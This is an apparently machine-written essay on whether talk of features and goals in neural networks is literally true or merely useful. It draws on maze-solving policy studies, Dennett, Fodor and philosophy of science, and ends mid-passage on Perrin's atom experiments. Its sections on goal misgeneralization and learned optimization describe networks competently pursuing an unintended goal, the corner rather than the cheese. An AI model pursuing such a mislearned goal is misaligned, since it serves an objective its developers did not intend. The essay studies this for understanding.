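# Realism and instrumentalism about goals and features inside neural networks

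## What is claimed when a network is said to have a feature or a goal?

An artificial neural network is a very large arithmetical formula whose numerical settings come from automated training, not from people writing them by hand. People who study trained networks rarely talk about the arithmetic. They say that a network has a feature for curves or for the colour blue, pursues a goal, or plans ahead. Realism about such a statement is the view that structure in the network makes it true or false, regardless of who is describing the network. Instrumentalism is the view that the statement is a tool for predicting and controlling the network and need not name anything inside it. Philosophers have long had the same argument about atoms and other things that no one could see, and some, most famously Daniel Dennett, have looked for a position between the two views.

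In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to steer a cartoon mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers then put it somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and ran to the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) took a closely related network and studied its internal workings. That network was trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and in new mazes its mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

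Someone watching the mouse might say that the network has a "cheese" feature, that it wants the cheese (or the corner), or that it searches for a route. These are separate claims, though they sound similar, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

### The numbers inside

The maze network has 3.5 million adjustable numbers. Most are weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another. The units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the unit's activation on that input. If a₀ is the input, the first layer computes a₁ = f₁(a₀), the second computes a₂ = f₂(a₁), and so on to the output, which here is a probability for each move the mouse could make. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every new picture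 of a maze.

A neuron is a single unit inside the network, with its own incoming and outgoing weights. A direction is a weighted sum of the activations of the units in a layer. Suppose two units have activations 2 and 1, and a direction weights them by 0.6 and 0.8. The value along the direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Activations of 0 and 2.5 give the same value, so the value along a direction can stay the same while both activations change. This matters because later layers may respond to the weighted sum and not to either unit alone.

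Training usually starts from random weights. The network attempts the task, a calculation determines whether a small increase in each weight would make the result better or worse, and every weight moves a little in the better direction. Repeating this step a very large number of times is called gradient descent. Developers design this procedure, but not what the network ends up computing. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand what the network computes.

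Researchers have two basic ways of looking for meaning in the activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the position of the cheese, from the activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see how the output changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain what each method lets a researcher claim, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. A successful probe shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer represents or computes refusal. A successful intervention shows that changing the layer changes how often the model refuses under the conditions tested, but not that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism.

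Mini and colleagues relied mainly on interventions. They studied the 128 channels at a point about halfway through the maze network. A channel is one detector applied at every place in the picture, so its activations form a grid, here 16 by 16. In 11 of the channels, the high values appeared to follow the cheese. The researchers overwrote those 11 channels with values copied from a different maze, then checked the square where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. The most likely move at that square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

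They also tried a cruder edit, setting a single activation in one channel to a large positive value. This often sent the mouse to the matching spot in the maze, and the mouse ignored the real cheese elsewhere. The edit did not always work, and it worked less well for spots far from the usual path to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better. Moving the cheese steered the mouse better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

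### From feature to goal to search

Saying that the network has a cheese feature means that part of its internal state stands for the cheese or its location. This claim can be stronger or weaker, depending on what "stands for" requires. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "representation". On the loosest usage, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. On a stricter one, the information must also bear on the system's tasks or come in a format that later stages could easily read. On the strictest, the system must actually use the information. For example, the brain of a rat looking for food in a maze may carry detailed information about the texture of the walls, which would help the rat climb out but not find its way. In the copying experiment, changing the 11 channels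 in the maze network changed where the mouse went, so they meet the strictest standard.

Attributing a goal to a network adds the claim that its behaviour is aimed at something. A network could have a cheese feature and use it to count pieces of cheese, or to keep the mouse away from them. Saying that the network wants the cheese implies that the mouse will tend to reach it from different starting points and with different arrangements of walls. A person could make this claim without the one about features, after watching the mouse but never looking inside the network.

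Goals are too easy to attribute when behaviour is the only constraint. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "behavioral objective" for whatever a system appears, from its behaviour, to be optimizing. The paper notes that even a bottle cap arguably has one, namely the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. That objective is consistent with everything the bottle cap does, but it is uninformative.

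To say that a network searches is to make a claim about how it produces its output. An inner optimizer is, roughly, a trained network that itself looks through options and ranks them by an objective it represents. Hubinger and colleagues argue that internal structure, not input-output behaviour, determines whether a network is one. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the searching beforehand. Likewise, a maze network could in principle store a good turn for each arrangement of walls and get the mouse to the cheese every time without comparing routes, in which case it would be false to say that it searches for a route.

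The edits to the cheese channels do not help much to distinguish a network that compares routes from one that simply moves towards the strongest signal, because both would respond to a false cheese signal.

### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the maze network, a channel's pattern of activations is the vehicle and the position of the cheese is the content.

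Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, use "feature" both for vehicles, the things in a network that represent something, and for what those vehicles represent. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two founding papers of the field. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles, but in the same paper they wrote of neurons that recognize "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues used "feature" for the colour red and a dog's snout, and elsewhere for directions in a network's activations.

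Recent papers still use "feature" both for what is encoded and for what encodes it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) describes features as human-interpretable properties that activations encode, while *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes them as directions that encode interpretable concepts.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that distinguishing the senses also separates two research questions. The first is which contents a network represents, for instance whether a language model represents facts about its user. The second is what the vehicles are, whether single neurons, directions or something else. Realists and instrumentalists disagree mostly about vehicles and their link to contents, not about whether the things represented, such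 as the cheese in the maze, exist.

Even among people who clearly mean the vehicle, some define a feature more strictly than others. For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is a subspace, roughly a direction or a set of directions, and whether it means anything is a separate question. By that standard, every network has endless features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature more strictly, as a geometric structure whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. For example, a neuron for "blue" would have to be active when the word "blue" appears and inactive otherwise, and turning it up or down would have to shift the output towards or away from blue things. People can easily disagree about whether a network "has" some feature only because they are using different definitions.

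### What the two views say about a network

In most sciences, realists and instrumentalists argue about things that are hard to observe. With a neural network, anyone who has a copy can read every weight and activation exactly and rerun an experiment as often as they like. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers still have to posit them and then look for them. The open question is whether a description at a higher level than the arithmetic describes structure that is really there.

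*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) links talk of "discovering" the factors behind the data to realism, and links talk of representations as artifacts of a network's architecture and training to the view that people impose structure for their own purposes. But the same researcher may talk both ways at different times, so wording is a poor guide to what researchers believe, and it is better to state the views as claims.

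A realist about the cheese feature holds that certain channels carry the position of the cheese, that they would do so even if no one had ever looked, and that this claim could be wrong even if it made good predictions. An instrumentalist holds that "cheese feature" is a useful summary of many facts about which edits change which moves. The instrumentalist accepts that those facts are real, but thinks the phrase describes nothing beyond them, so a different summary that predicted equally well would be equally good.

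A realist about goals, in this sense, thinks there is a fact about whether a network has them, and can conclude that the maze network has none. Someone can also be a realist about features and an instrumentalist about goals without contradiction.

A realist needs to distinguish getting a network's outputs right from getting its workings right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's own. For example, people add numbers by carrying digits, but a small network that learned modular addition (the kind used on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2) used a method based on Fourier transforms. Sharkey and colleagues say researchers understood this method only in retrospect. An explanation that the network carried digits might have predicted every answer and still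 been false.

One difficulty is that whether steps match depends on how finely one divides them. Sharkey and colleagues speak of carving a network "at its joints". Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one right way to divide it, and would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This does not quite make them instrumentalists, since several ways of dividing a network could each describe real causes, but a realist still needs to explain which descriptions count. Barez and colleagues list as an open problem whether several valid interpretations are acceptable or researchers should expect a unique one.

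### Where two descriptions part

This matters in practice because descriptions that fit a network's past behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour in the future. In the training mazes of Langosco and colleagues, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" predicted the same success, so watching the mouse reach its target there could not have told them apart. Hubinger and colleagues had imagined a similar case two years before, with an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes, but not in mazes where the doors are blue.

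Langosco and colleagues also ran the experiment with colour and shape. They trained a network to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

Realists and instrumentalists can agree that the outcome was settled before the test, because the weights were already fixed. They disagree about what the words "it is after yellow things" add. If the words name part of the mechanism, then finding that part beforehand would have been a reason to expect the network to choose the gem, and would be a reason to expect similar choices in untested situations. If they only summarize past behaviour, they can be trusted only in situations roughly like those tested. The difference hardly matters for a maze, but it matters a good deal for a capable system, because a system that breaks down in a new situation is generally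 less dangerous than one that competently pursues the wrong thing, as the essay *2-D Robustness* points out.

More varied training can remove a particular ambiguity. In a video game where the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in 2% of training levels made the network much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level. But varying the training only separates descriptions that somebody has thought of. The original behaviour in the coin game looked like "move right", but it could also have been "move towards the tall wall at the end", and it took further experiments to make that second description less likely.

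The maze network of Mini and colleagues fits neither of the simple accounts. In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, predicting "cheese" every time would have been right 71.4% of the time. A formula using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point of choice was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps needed to walk there. This is much easier to explain if nearby cheese simply attracts the mouse more strongly than if the network compares the lengths of routes.

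## What positions lie between literal truth and useful fiction?

In the 1970s a designer of chess programs criticized a rival's program to Daniel Dennett, saying that it thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But Dennett noted, in a review of a book by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that nothing inside the program amounted to the thought "I should get my queen out early".

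Suppose a chess program looks a few moves ahead and scores each position by adding up the value of its pieces, plus a bonus for every square they can move to. The queen has no moves at the start of a game and up to 27 from the middle of an empty board, so the program will tend to bring it out early, though its code contains no rule for doing so. Philosophers have defended a range of positions between saying that the program literally wants to bring its queen out early and saying that it doesn't, but that it helps to talk as if it did.

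### States in the head and patterns in behaviour

Fodor held that beliefs and desires are literally states inside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes his hypothesis that thinking takes place in a mental language that the brain physically realizes. Sentences in this language have parts that combine by rules, and mental processes respond only to their form. Fodor argued that this explains why people can think endlessly many new thoughts, and why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. On his view, a program wants to bring its queen out early only if some state inside it has that content and helps cause the queen's moves.

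The chess program is a problem for this view because attributing the desire to it predicts its moves well, even though it contains no corresponding state. Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a system can follow a rule without containing a statement of it, as long as it represents the things it is reasoning about. The program has to represent queens and squares, but not its own policy on queens. This reply preserves the hypothesis, but it also means that much successful talk about wanting does not refer to the kind of state Fodor was defending.

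Dennett argues that people can predict a system from its physics, from its design if they assume it works as intended, or by taking what he calls the intentional stance: they assume the system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. This is how anyone can predict that a person will duck a flying brick, even though nobody can trace every photon and nerve signal involved. The stance is fallible, and Dennett remarks in *Real Patterns* (1991) that in chess it usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves. He would still count "it wants its queen out early" as true of a chess program if it reliably predicts the program's play.

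Dennett's standard for having goals can seem too easy to meet. An enormous table listing a move for every possible position could make exactly the same moves as a chess program, and the intentional stance would predict them just as well. Anyone who thinks that wanting depends on how a system produces its moves will object that Dennett's standard leaves out the process that matters.

It is also hard to say whether Dennett is a realist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Mental Representation* lists him among those who deny that mental representations exist, yet in *Real Patterns* he calls beliefs "quite real enough to call real" if talking about them yields good predictions. He compares them to centres of gravity, which are only mathematical points. One critic objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, and another that they are perfectly real. Dennett replies with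 his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity but useless, whereas centres of gravity help to describe real forces.

### Counting the dots

Dennett uses six printed frames to explain when a pattern is real. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. A program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones in each row, which makes five black squares, and added random noise. The noise ranges from 1% of the dots in the cleanest frame to 50% in the noisiest, which looks like static.

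Sending someone a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Another way is to send the rule and then the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to give the number of any dot (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so at 1% noise, listing the 9 exceptions takes 90 bits. At 10% noise this method saves nothing, because listing the 90 exceptions takes 900 bits, as many as the whole frame. A better code identifies the whole set of exceptions at once. There are C(900, *k*) possible sets of *k* exceptions, so log₂ C(900, *k*) bits are enough to identify the set. The totals below include a rough allowance of 50 bits for the rule and the number of exceptions.

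| Noise | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Total bits | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 70 | 120 | 780 |
| 10% | 90 | 418 | 468 | 432 |
| 25% | 225 | 725 | 775 | 125 |
| 33% | 297 | 818 | 868 | 32 |
| 50% | 450 | 895 | 945 | −45 |

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if no one ever thinks of that description. So the squares are real when a third of the dots are wrong, but not when half are. Giving each frame a one-letter name would not count as a shorter description, because a system that could name every possible 900-dot frame would need names 900 bits long.

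The frame with 33% noise is a borderline case. If the rule and the count took 90 bits instead of 50, the saving would disappear, so the verdict depends on the description language. With more data of the same kind, this fixed overhead would soon stop mattering.

People who only want to bet on the next dot can ignore the exceptions and remember "squares, with 25% noise". Similarly, "It wants its queen out early" sums up many chess games in one line but is sometimes wrong.

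Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, a huge arrangement of these cells could be a computer that plays chess. Every cell can be observed, much as every activation in a neural network can, and applying the rule predicts everything perfectly. But someone who knew only about the cells would miss a way of predicting them that takes far less computation, which is to work out White's best move.

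Fodor and Dennett disagree about what has to produce a pattern that predicts well. Fodor expects a clean process with noise added, like the one that printed the six frames. Dennett also made frames by nearly the opposite process. He started with blurred clusters of black dots, then repeatedly picked a narrow window at random and gave every dot in it the majority colour. The results look similar, but they can be told apart on close inspection because the second process more often puts an edge one dot too early or too late. Dennett thinks it can be reasonable to ignore this difference. But someone who asks whether a network contains a goal is asking, in large part, which kind of process produces the pattern in its behaviour.

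Dennett's test may also count too many patterns as real, because the same data can be divided into pattern and noise in many ways. He accepts that rival patterns can both pass. Two people might interpret the same woman differently and both predict her well, while disagreeing about some of her most important decisions. Each can treat their failed predictions as noise, and Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about who is right. Similarly, one opponent might say that the chess program wants its queen out early and another that it wants open lines. Both might win money betting on its moves. Dennett's patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them, as a realist would want, but finding one does not rule out its rivals.

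Paul Churchland, the best-known eliminativist, agreed that talk of beliefs and desires predicts well, but he expected people to give it up once neuroscience found a much better pattern. An eliminativist would say that the chess program has no wants, only a scoring rule and a search, and for such a small program this is convincing. Dennett objects that although a lower-level description can always explain more of the noise, few people will adopt it if it is hardly shorter than a list of every neuron. People could not use a list of billions of weights, so an eliminativist about large networks needs to offer a replacement vocabulary that they could use.

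### Believing only part of a theory

Philosophers of science have developed other positions while debating how much to believe of successful theories about things like atoms and electrons. Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism takes such theories literally. *Constructive Empiricism* (2023) explains that, on this view, someone who accepts a theory has to believe only that it is right about what people can observe. "The program wants its queen out early" would then literally mean that the program has a want, but a chess player could rely on the sentence while remaining agnostic about whether it is true. Dennett, by contrast, thinks the right kind of predictive success makes it true.

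Critics have mostly attacked the line between what people can and cannot observe. Grover Maxwell pointed out in 1962 that there is a gradual progression from looking through a window to looking through glasses, binoculars, and a microscope. Van Fraassen counted only what the unaided human senses can detect as observable.

The distinction between observable and unobservable is awkward to apply to neural networks. Nobody can see an activation, but a computer can print its value. If printed activations count as observed, then it is an observable fact that activation along a certain direction is high when the queen is exposed, and a constructive empiricist need only be agnostic about whether the direction *represents* the exposed queen. If they do not count, a constructive empiricist has to be agnostic about arithmetic that engineers programmed themselves.

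Ian Hacking's entity realism holds that people who can use a thing as a tool have the best possible reason to believe in it, even if their theories about it are wrong. His example in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) is an experiment in which physicists sprayed electrons and positrons onto a small metal ball to change its charge. An entity realist will accept that the bonus for the queen's squares is real if lowering it keeps the queen on its home square, but the chess program has no separate "want" to adjust.

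Richmond points out in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that manipulating a thing shows only that it exists, not that it has the property its name implies. Someone who stubs a toe on a tree has good evidence that something is there, though biologists have no agreed account of what makes something a tree. Likewise, intervening on part of a network can show that something is there without showing that it is a goal or a feature. Causal abstraction tries to show more by comparing interventions on a simple model with matching interventions on the network.

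Richmond thinks neuroscientists can do without a definition of representation. On this view, the notion matters because it lets them use the structure of one thing as a model of another. Researchers who study the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, say that a pin and slot inside it represent the uneven motion of the moon. This lets them use the moon's motion as a model of how the parts move one another. Similarly, when neuroscientists say that a mouse's brain represents distances and directions, they can use the relation between the path the mouse has taken and the shortest way home as a model of the causal processes in its brain.

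Such a model can be wrong about those causes, so Richmond is not an instrumentalist in the usual sense. For the chess program, the approach works well for a number in memory that stands for the queen's square, because a programmer who treats the number that way can work out how it should change when the queen moves.

An obvious objection is that neuroscientists argue about what brain areas represent as if there were a fact of the matter, such as whether one area represents faces in particular or a broader category. Richmond replies that they are really arguing about which tasks the area contributes to and which model of it is accurate. That seems right about much of the research, but it makes what a system represents depend partly on what researchers want to explain, and a realist about features wants an answer that doesn't depend on that.

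### Would success be a miracle?

The best-known argument for scientific realism is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this no-miracles argument to neural networks twice, first to the networks themselves, which resemble theories in that they compress data and predict new cases. They argue that it would be miraculous for a network to do this so well if nothing in it corresponded to anything in the world.

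Ayonrinde and Jaburi next apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks. An explanation might predict the activations at every layer, not only the final output. These activations might also carry information about some property, and the network might use that information. Researchers might even be able to make the network mistake an input for one with that property by copying in activations from elsewhere. If all this were true, they argue, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation had little to do with how the network works. They conclude that "we ought to be realists about features".

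An explanation of the chess program based on the bonus for available squares could meet this standard if it correctly predicted every intermediate score, but an explanation based on a desire to bring the queen out early would not meet it if it predicted only the moves.

Inferring what a network represents from its success is the weaker of the two steps. The network that learned to find cheese in the top-right corner did well in training without tracking the cheese. Something in the mazes explained its success, but not what an observer would have guessed.

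Van Fraassen replies more generally that the success of current theories is no miracle because unsuccessful ones do not survive. Interpretability research has a similar filter, since researchers tend to drop explanations that fail their tests. Passing a test is then weaker evidence when more of the initial explanations were wrong. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidate explanations are right, and that all 10 pass along with 5% of the wrong ones. About 60 will pass, and only one in six of those will be right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a version of the no-miracles argument that accounts for such base rates, and they concede that the tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak.

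The history of science is also a problem for the argument. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed theories that were successful in their day but posited things that do not exist, such as caloric, a fluid that supposedly carried heat. The most awkward case is the ether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory implied that there should be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc. Hardly anyone expected this, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Physicists later gave up the ether anyway. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that good explanations should mention only real entities, and they use the ether as an example of something that disqualifies an explanation, but a physicist in Fresnel's time could have applied that rule and kept the ether.

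Structural realism is a response to this record. John Worrall argued in 1989 that although physicists abandoned the ether, Fresnel's equations for reflected light survived in the electromagnetic theory that replaced his. On this view, people should believe a theory's claims about how things are related, but not its claims about what those things are. In the chess program, the real thing would be how the score and the move depend on the squares open to the queen, whether or not anyone calls this a want.

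The mathematician Max Newman raised the classic objection in 1928, arguing that a claim about structure alone is almost empty. Any collection can be matched to any structure of the same size unless one specifies which relations count. A network with millions of activations allows many such matches.

In one small case, interpretability researchers produced an explanation that passed its tests but was wrong about the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe it in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*. Two teams studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both looked valid. A third team then noticed that the proposed mechanisms were inconsistent with each other, so at least one explanation had to be wrong.

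Atoms were part of the best theory before Jean Perrin's experiments in the early twentieth century, but Maddy (2020) argues in *On the question of realism* that they were not fully confirmed until afterwards. If that is right, an explanation's success is a good reason to look for the features it mentions, but we need evidence about those features in particular to believe in them.

### Features without goals, and goals without features

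A person can take different positions on different goals and features. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that the language model Claude 3 Sonnet has a Golden Gate Bridge feature. The feature responds to the bridge in different languages and in pictures, its strongest responses are only to the bridge, and turning it up makes the model mention the bridge constantly. They add that researchers still debate whether the method used to find such features identifies a model's genuine features.

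Someone could accept this feature as real and still think that talk of the model's goals only summarizes many learned behaviours. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope call this view of goals "goal reductionism". The chess program's bonus for available squares, for example, is a definite part of it, while "it wants its queen out early" summarizes what the bonus and the search do together.

One can also be a realist about goals and an instrumentalist about features. Suppose a large chess network can win from almost any good position, against any opponent. The claim that it is trying to checkmate would then predict its play across an enormous range of games, and would be true because of dispositions that its weights determine. But there might be many equally good ways to divide its activations into features, and no fact that makes one of them right. Someone could reasonably say that the goal is real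 and that a "king safety feature" is just a convenient way to divide up the activations.

The table lists what would make holders of each position more or less willing to say that the chess program wants to get its queen out early, or to accept whatever part of that claim they take seriously.

| Position | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor's realism | A state with that content helps to cause the queen's moves | A complete account of the moves includes no such state |
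| Dennett's real patterns | The description predicts new games cheaply | It predicts no better than chance |
| Constructive empiricism | Correct predictions justify using the claim, but never belief in the want | The observable moves come out wrong |
| Entity realism | Researchers can use the state to control other things | Changing the state has no reliable effect |
| Structural realism | The same relations survive in better explanations | Better explanations drop the relations |
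| Richmond's account | Treating a state as standing for the queen gives an accurate causal model | A model without representations does better |
| Eliminativism | Every replacement is as unwieldy as a list of weights | A usable lower-level description predicts better |

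## How was the dispute over atoms settled, and does it compare?

In the 1890s many scientists used atoms in their calculations without believing atoms existed. By about 1913 nearly all of them believed it, largely because of experiments on grains of resin drifting in water. Philosophers still disagree about why those experiments were convincing, but their answers suggest some tests for claims about features and goals.

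### Atoms against energy

The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann was the leading atomist. According to the kinetic theory he helped develop, a gas consists of moving molecules, its pressure comes from their impacts on the walls of its container, and its heat is their motion. The energeticists, among them the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Georg Helm, wanted to build physics on energy instead. They started from the laws of thermodynamics, which relate heat, work and temperature without assuming that molecules exist.

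*Colloidal suspensions, Brownian motion, molecular reality* (Haw, 2002) explains that opponents of atoms regarded molecules as a convenient fiction. They accepted that picturing molecules might help someone discover a law, but thought scientists should then keep the law and drop the picture. Ostwald complained in 1895 that atomists were following a hypothesis that no experiment could ever verify. The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach went further. *Einstein's invention of Brownian motion* (Renn, 2005) describes him as rejecting any entity that the senses cannot perceive directly. A good enough experiment could answer Ostwald's complaint, but it is less clear what could have answered Mach's.

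In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (2008), van Fraassen points out that the energeticists also posited unobservable things. They treated energy as a kind of stuff, split it into two factors called capacity and intensity, and invented new kinds of energy when particular cases required them, so they were not instrumentalists about everything unobservable. He thinks both sides faced the same challenge of connecting their theoretical quantities to something measurable.

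They also disagreed about the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids a machine that runs forever on the heat of its surroundings. If heat is the random motion of molecules, the law holds only on average, and small exceptions should happen all the time. Many energeticists disliked the idea that a basic law might be statistical.

### Reasons for doubt

John Dalton's atomic theory of 1808 involved three quantities: the proportions by weight in which elements combine, the number of atoms of each kind in a molecule, and the relative weights of the atoms. Any two of these determine the third, but chemists could measure only the proportions. Water, for example, contains about 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If a water molecule has one atom of each, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, but if it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, the ratio is 16. The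 chemist William Wollaston complained in 1814 that the choice between such formulas was "purely theoretical".

Chemists tried to solve this problem by adding hypotheses. Amedeo Avogadro had proposed in 1811 that equal volumes of any two gases, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. This let chemists compare the weights of molecules by weighing equal volumes of gas. But in the 1820s Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour and got results that seemed to contradict Avogadro's hypothesis. By 1836 he wanted to "erase the word 'atom' from science".

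Philosophers often quote this remark as an example of prejudice against unobservable things. Van Fraassen thinks they misread it, because Dumas says in the previous sentence that what chemists call atoms are really groups of molecules, which is itself a claim about unobservable things. Dumas objected that different measurements implied inconsistent atomic weights. Avogadro's hypothesis was correct, but Dumas was wrong about how many atoms the molecules of each vapour contain.

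The kinetic theory also predicted the wrong value for a quantity that is easy to measure. A gas takes more heat to warm up at constant pressure than at constant volume, because at constant pressure it expands and does work. According to the theory, the ratio of the two amounts is (*n* + 2)/*n*, where *n* is the number of independent ways a molecule can move. A hard ball that only travels through space has *n* = 3, which gives a ratio of 5/3, or 1.67. Experiments on common gases gave about 1.4. If the molecules can also rotate about all three axes, *n* is 6 and the ratio is 1.33, which is too low, and vibrations lower it further. James Clerk Maxwell, one of the theory's founders, concluded in 1860 that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis".

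Boltzmann's model of a molecule as a rigid dumb-bell gave the right ratio. A dumb-bell has *n* = 5, since spinning about its long axis does not count, and 7/5 is 1.4. But real molecules should also vibrate, and no one could explain why their vibrations took up no heat. Quantum theory eventually explained it. Physicists were still discussing the problem at a 1911 conference where Perrin presented his results, so his experiments did not remove every good reason for doubt.

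In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (1926), Perrin asks what would happen if every atom became a thousand times smaller, or infinitely small. The laws of chemistry would stay the same, because they depend only on ratios. So even flawless chemistry could not have shown that matter comes in pieces of a definite size. To show that, someone had to find an absolute number.

Perrin wanted to determine Avogadro's number, *N*, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. Physicists had already estimated it from the viscosity of gases, but their answers ranged from 40 × 10²² to 120 × 10²² and depended on simplifying assumptions, for instance that molecules are spheres.

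### Grains as giant molecules

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown watched tiny grains from pollen jittering in water. Other materials did the same, including fragments of an Egyptian sphinx, so the movement was not a sign of life. Over the following decades people attributed it to currents, vibration, evaporation, light and electricity. In the late 1880s Léon Gouy showed convincingly that outside influences such as vibration and light were not responsible. He also noted that the grains could in principle drive a wheel by pushing a tiny paddle back and forth, which the second law of thermodynamics seemed to forbid.

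The obvious remaining explanation was that molecules of the liquid were knocking the grains about, but calculation and measurement both seemed to count against it. Karl von Nägeli calculated in 1879 that molecules were far too light to give a grain any noticeable speed. Felix Exner, who favoured the molecular explanation, measured the grains' speeds in 1900 and found much less energy than the kinetic theory required. Boltzmann overlooked the grains' motion as evidence for molecules. Renn notes that Boltzmann, in his book on gases, denied that gas molecules could visibly move a suspended body.

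Exner had measured the wrong quantity, because a grain changes direction so often that its apparent speed depends on the time between observations. Albert Einstein showed in 1905 that a grain's typical distance from its starting point should grow with the square root of the time. A grain that typically moves 5 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) in 30 seconds will therefore typically move 0.5 µm in 0.3 seconds. Dividing distance by time gives 0.17 µm per second over the longer interval and 1.7 µm per second over the shorter one, and neither is the grain's real speed.

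Einstein also found a point on which the two theories disagreed. In the kinetic theory, a visible grain is a very large molecule, so grains should spread out and exert pressure as a gas does. Haw explains that under classical thermodynamics they should exert no such pressure.

Perrin's first method relied on this pressure, though he began the work without knowing the details of Einstein's theory. Air gets thinner with height, and it would thin out faster if its molecules were heavier. Perrin reasoned that if grains suspended in a liquid behave like molecules, they should also thin out with height when left to settle. He dissolved gamboge, a yellow resin, in alcohol, added water so that it formed tiny spheres, and sorted these by size in a centrifuge. After several months of daily work, he had obtained a few tenths of a gram of grains of nearly equal size from a kilogram of resin.

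He then looked at a drop through a microscope that kept only a thin layer in focus, and counted the grains at different heights. In the first experiments he narrowed the view to about five grains so that he could count them at a glance. The number of grains fell by the same fraction with each equal step upwards, as the density of air does.

In oxygen at 0 °C, the density halves with every 5 kilometres of height. In one of Perrin's suspensions it halved every 6 µm, a distance about 830 million times shorter. If the grains obey the gas laws, the weight of each grain, minus the weight of the water it displaces, must be about 830 million times that of an oxygen molecule. If the grains are 0.75 µm across, about the size he prepared, and 1.2 times as dense as water, each has an effective mass of about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams. Dividing by 830 million, and ignoring the small difference in temperature,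 gives a mass of about 5.3 × 10⁻²³ grams for an oxygen molecule, so 32 grams of oxygen contain about 6 × 10²³ molecules.

The second method used Einstein's formula for how far a grain drifts:

x²/2t = RT/(6πaζN)

Here x² is the average squared distance that grains move along one direction in time t, R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature, a is the radius of a grain and ζ is the viscosity of the liquid. We can measure everything except N. For example, grains with a radius of 0.5 µm in water at 20 °C might typically drift 5 µm in 30 seconds.

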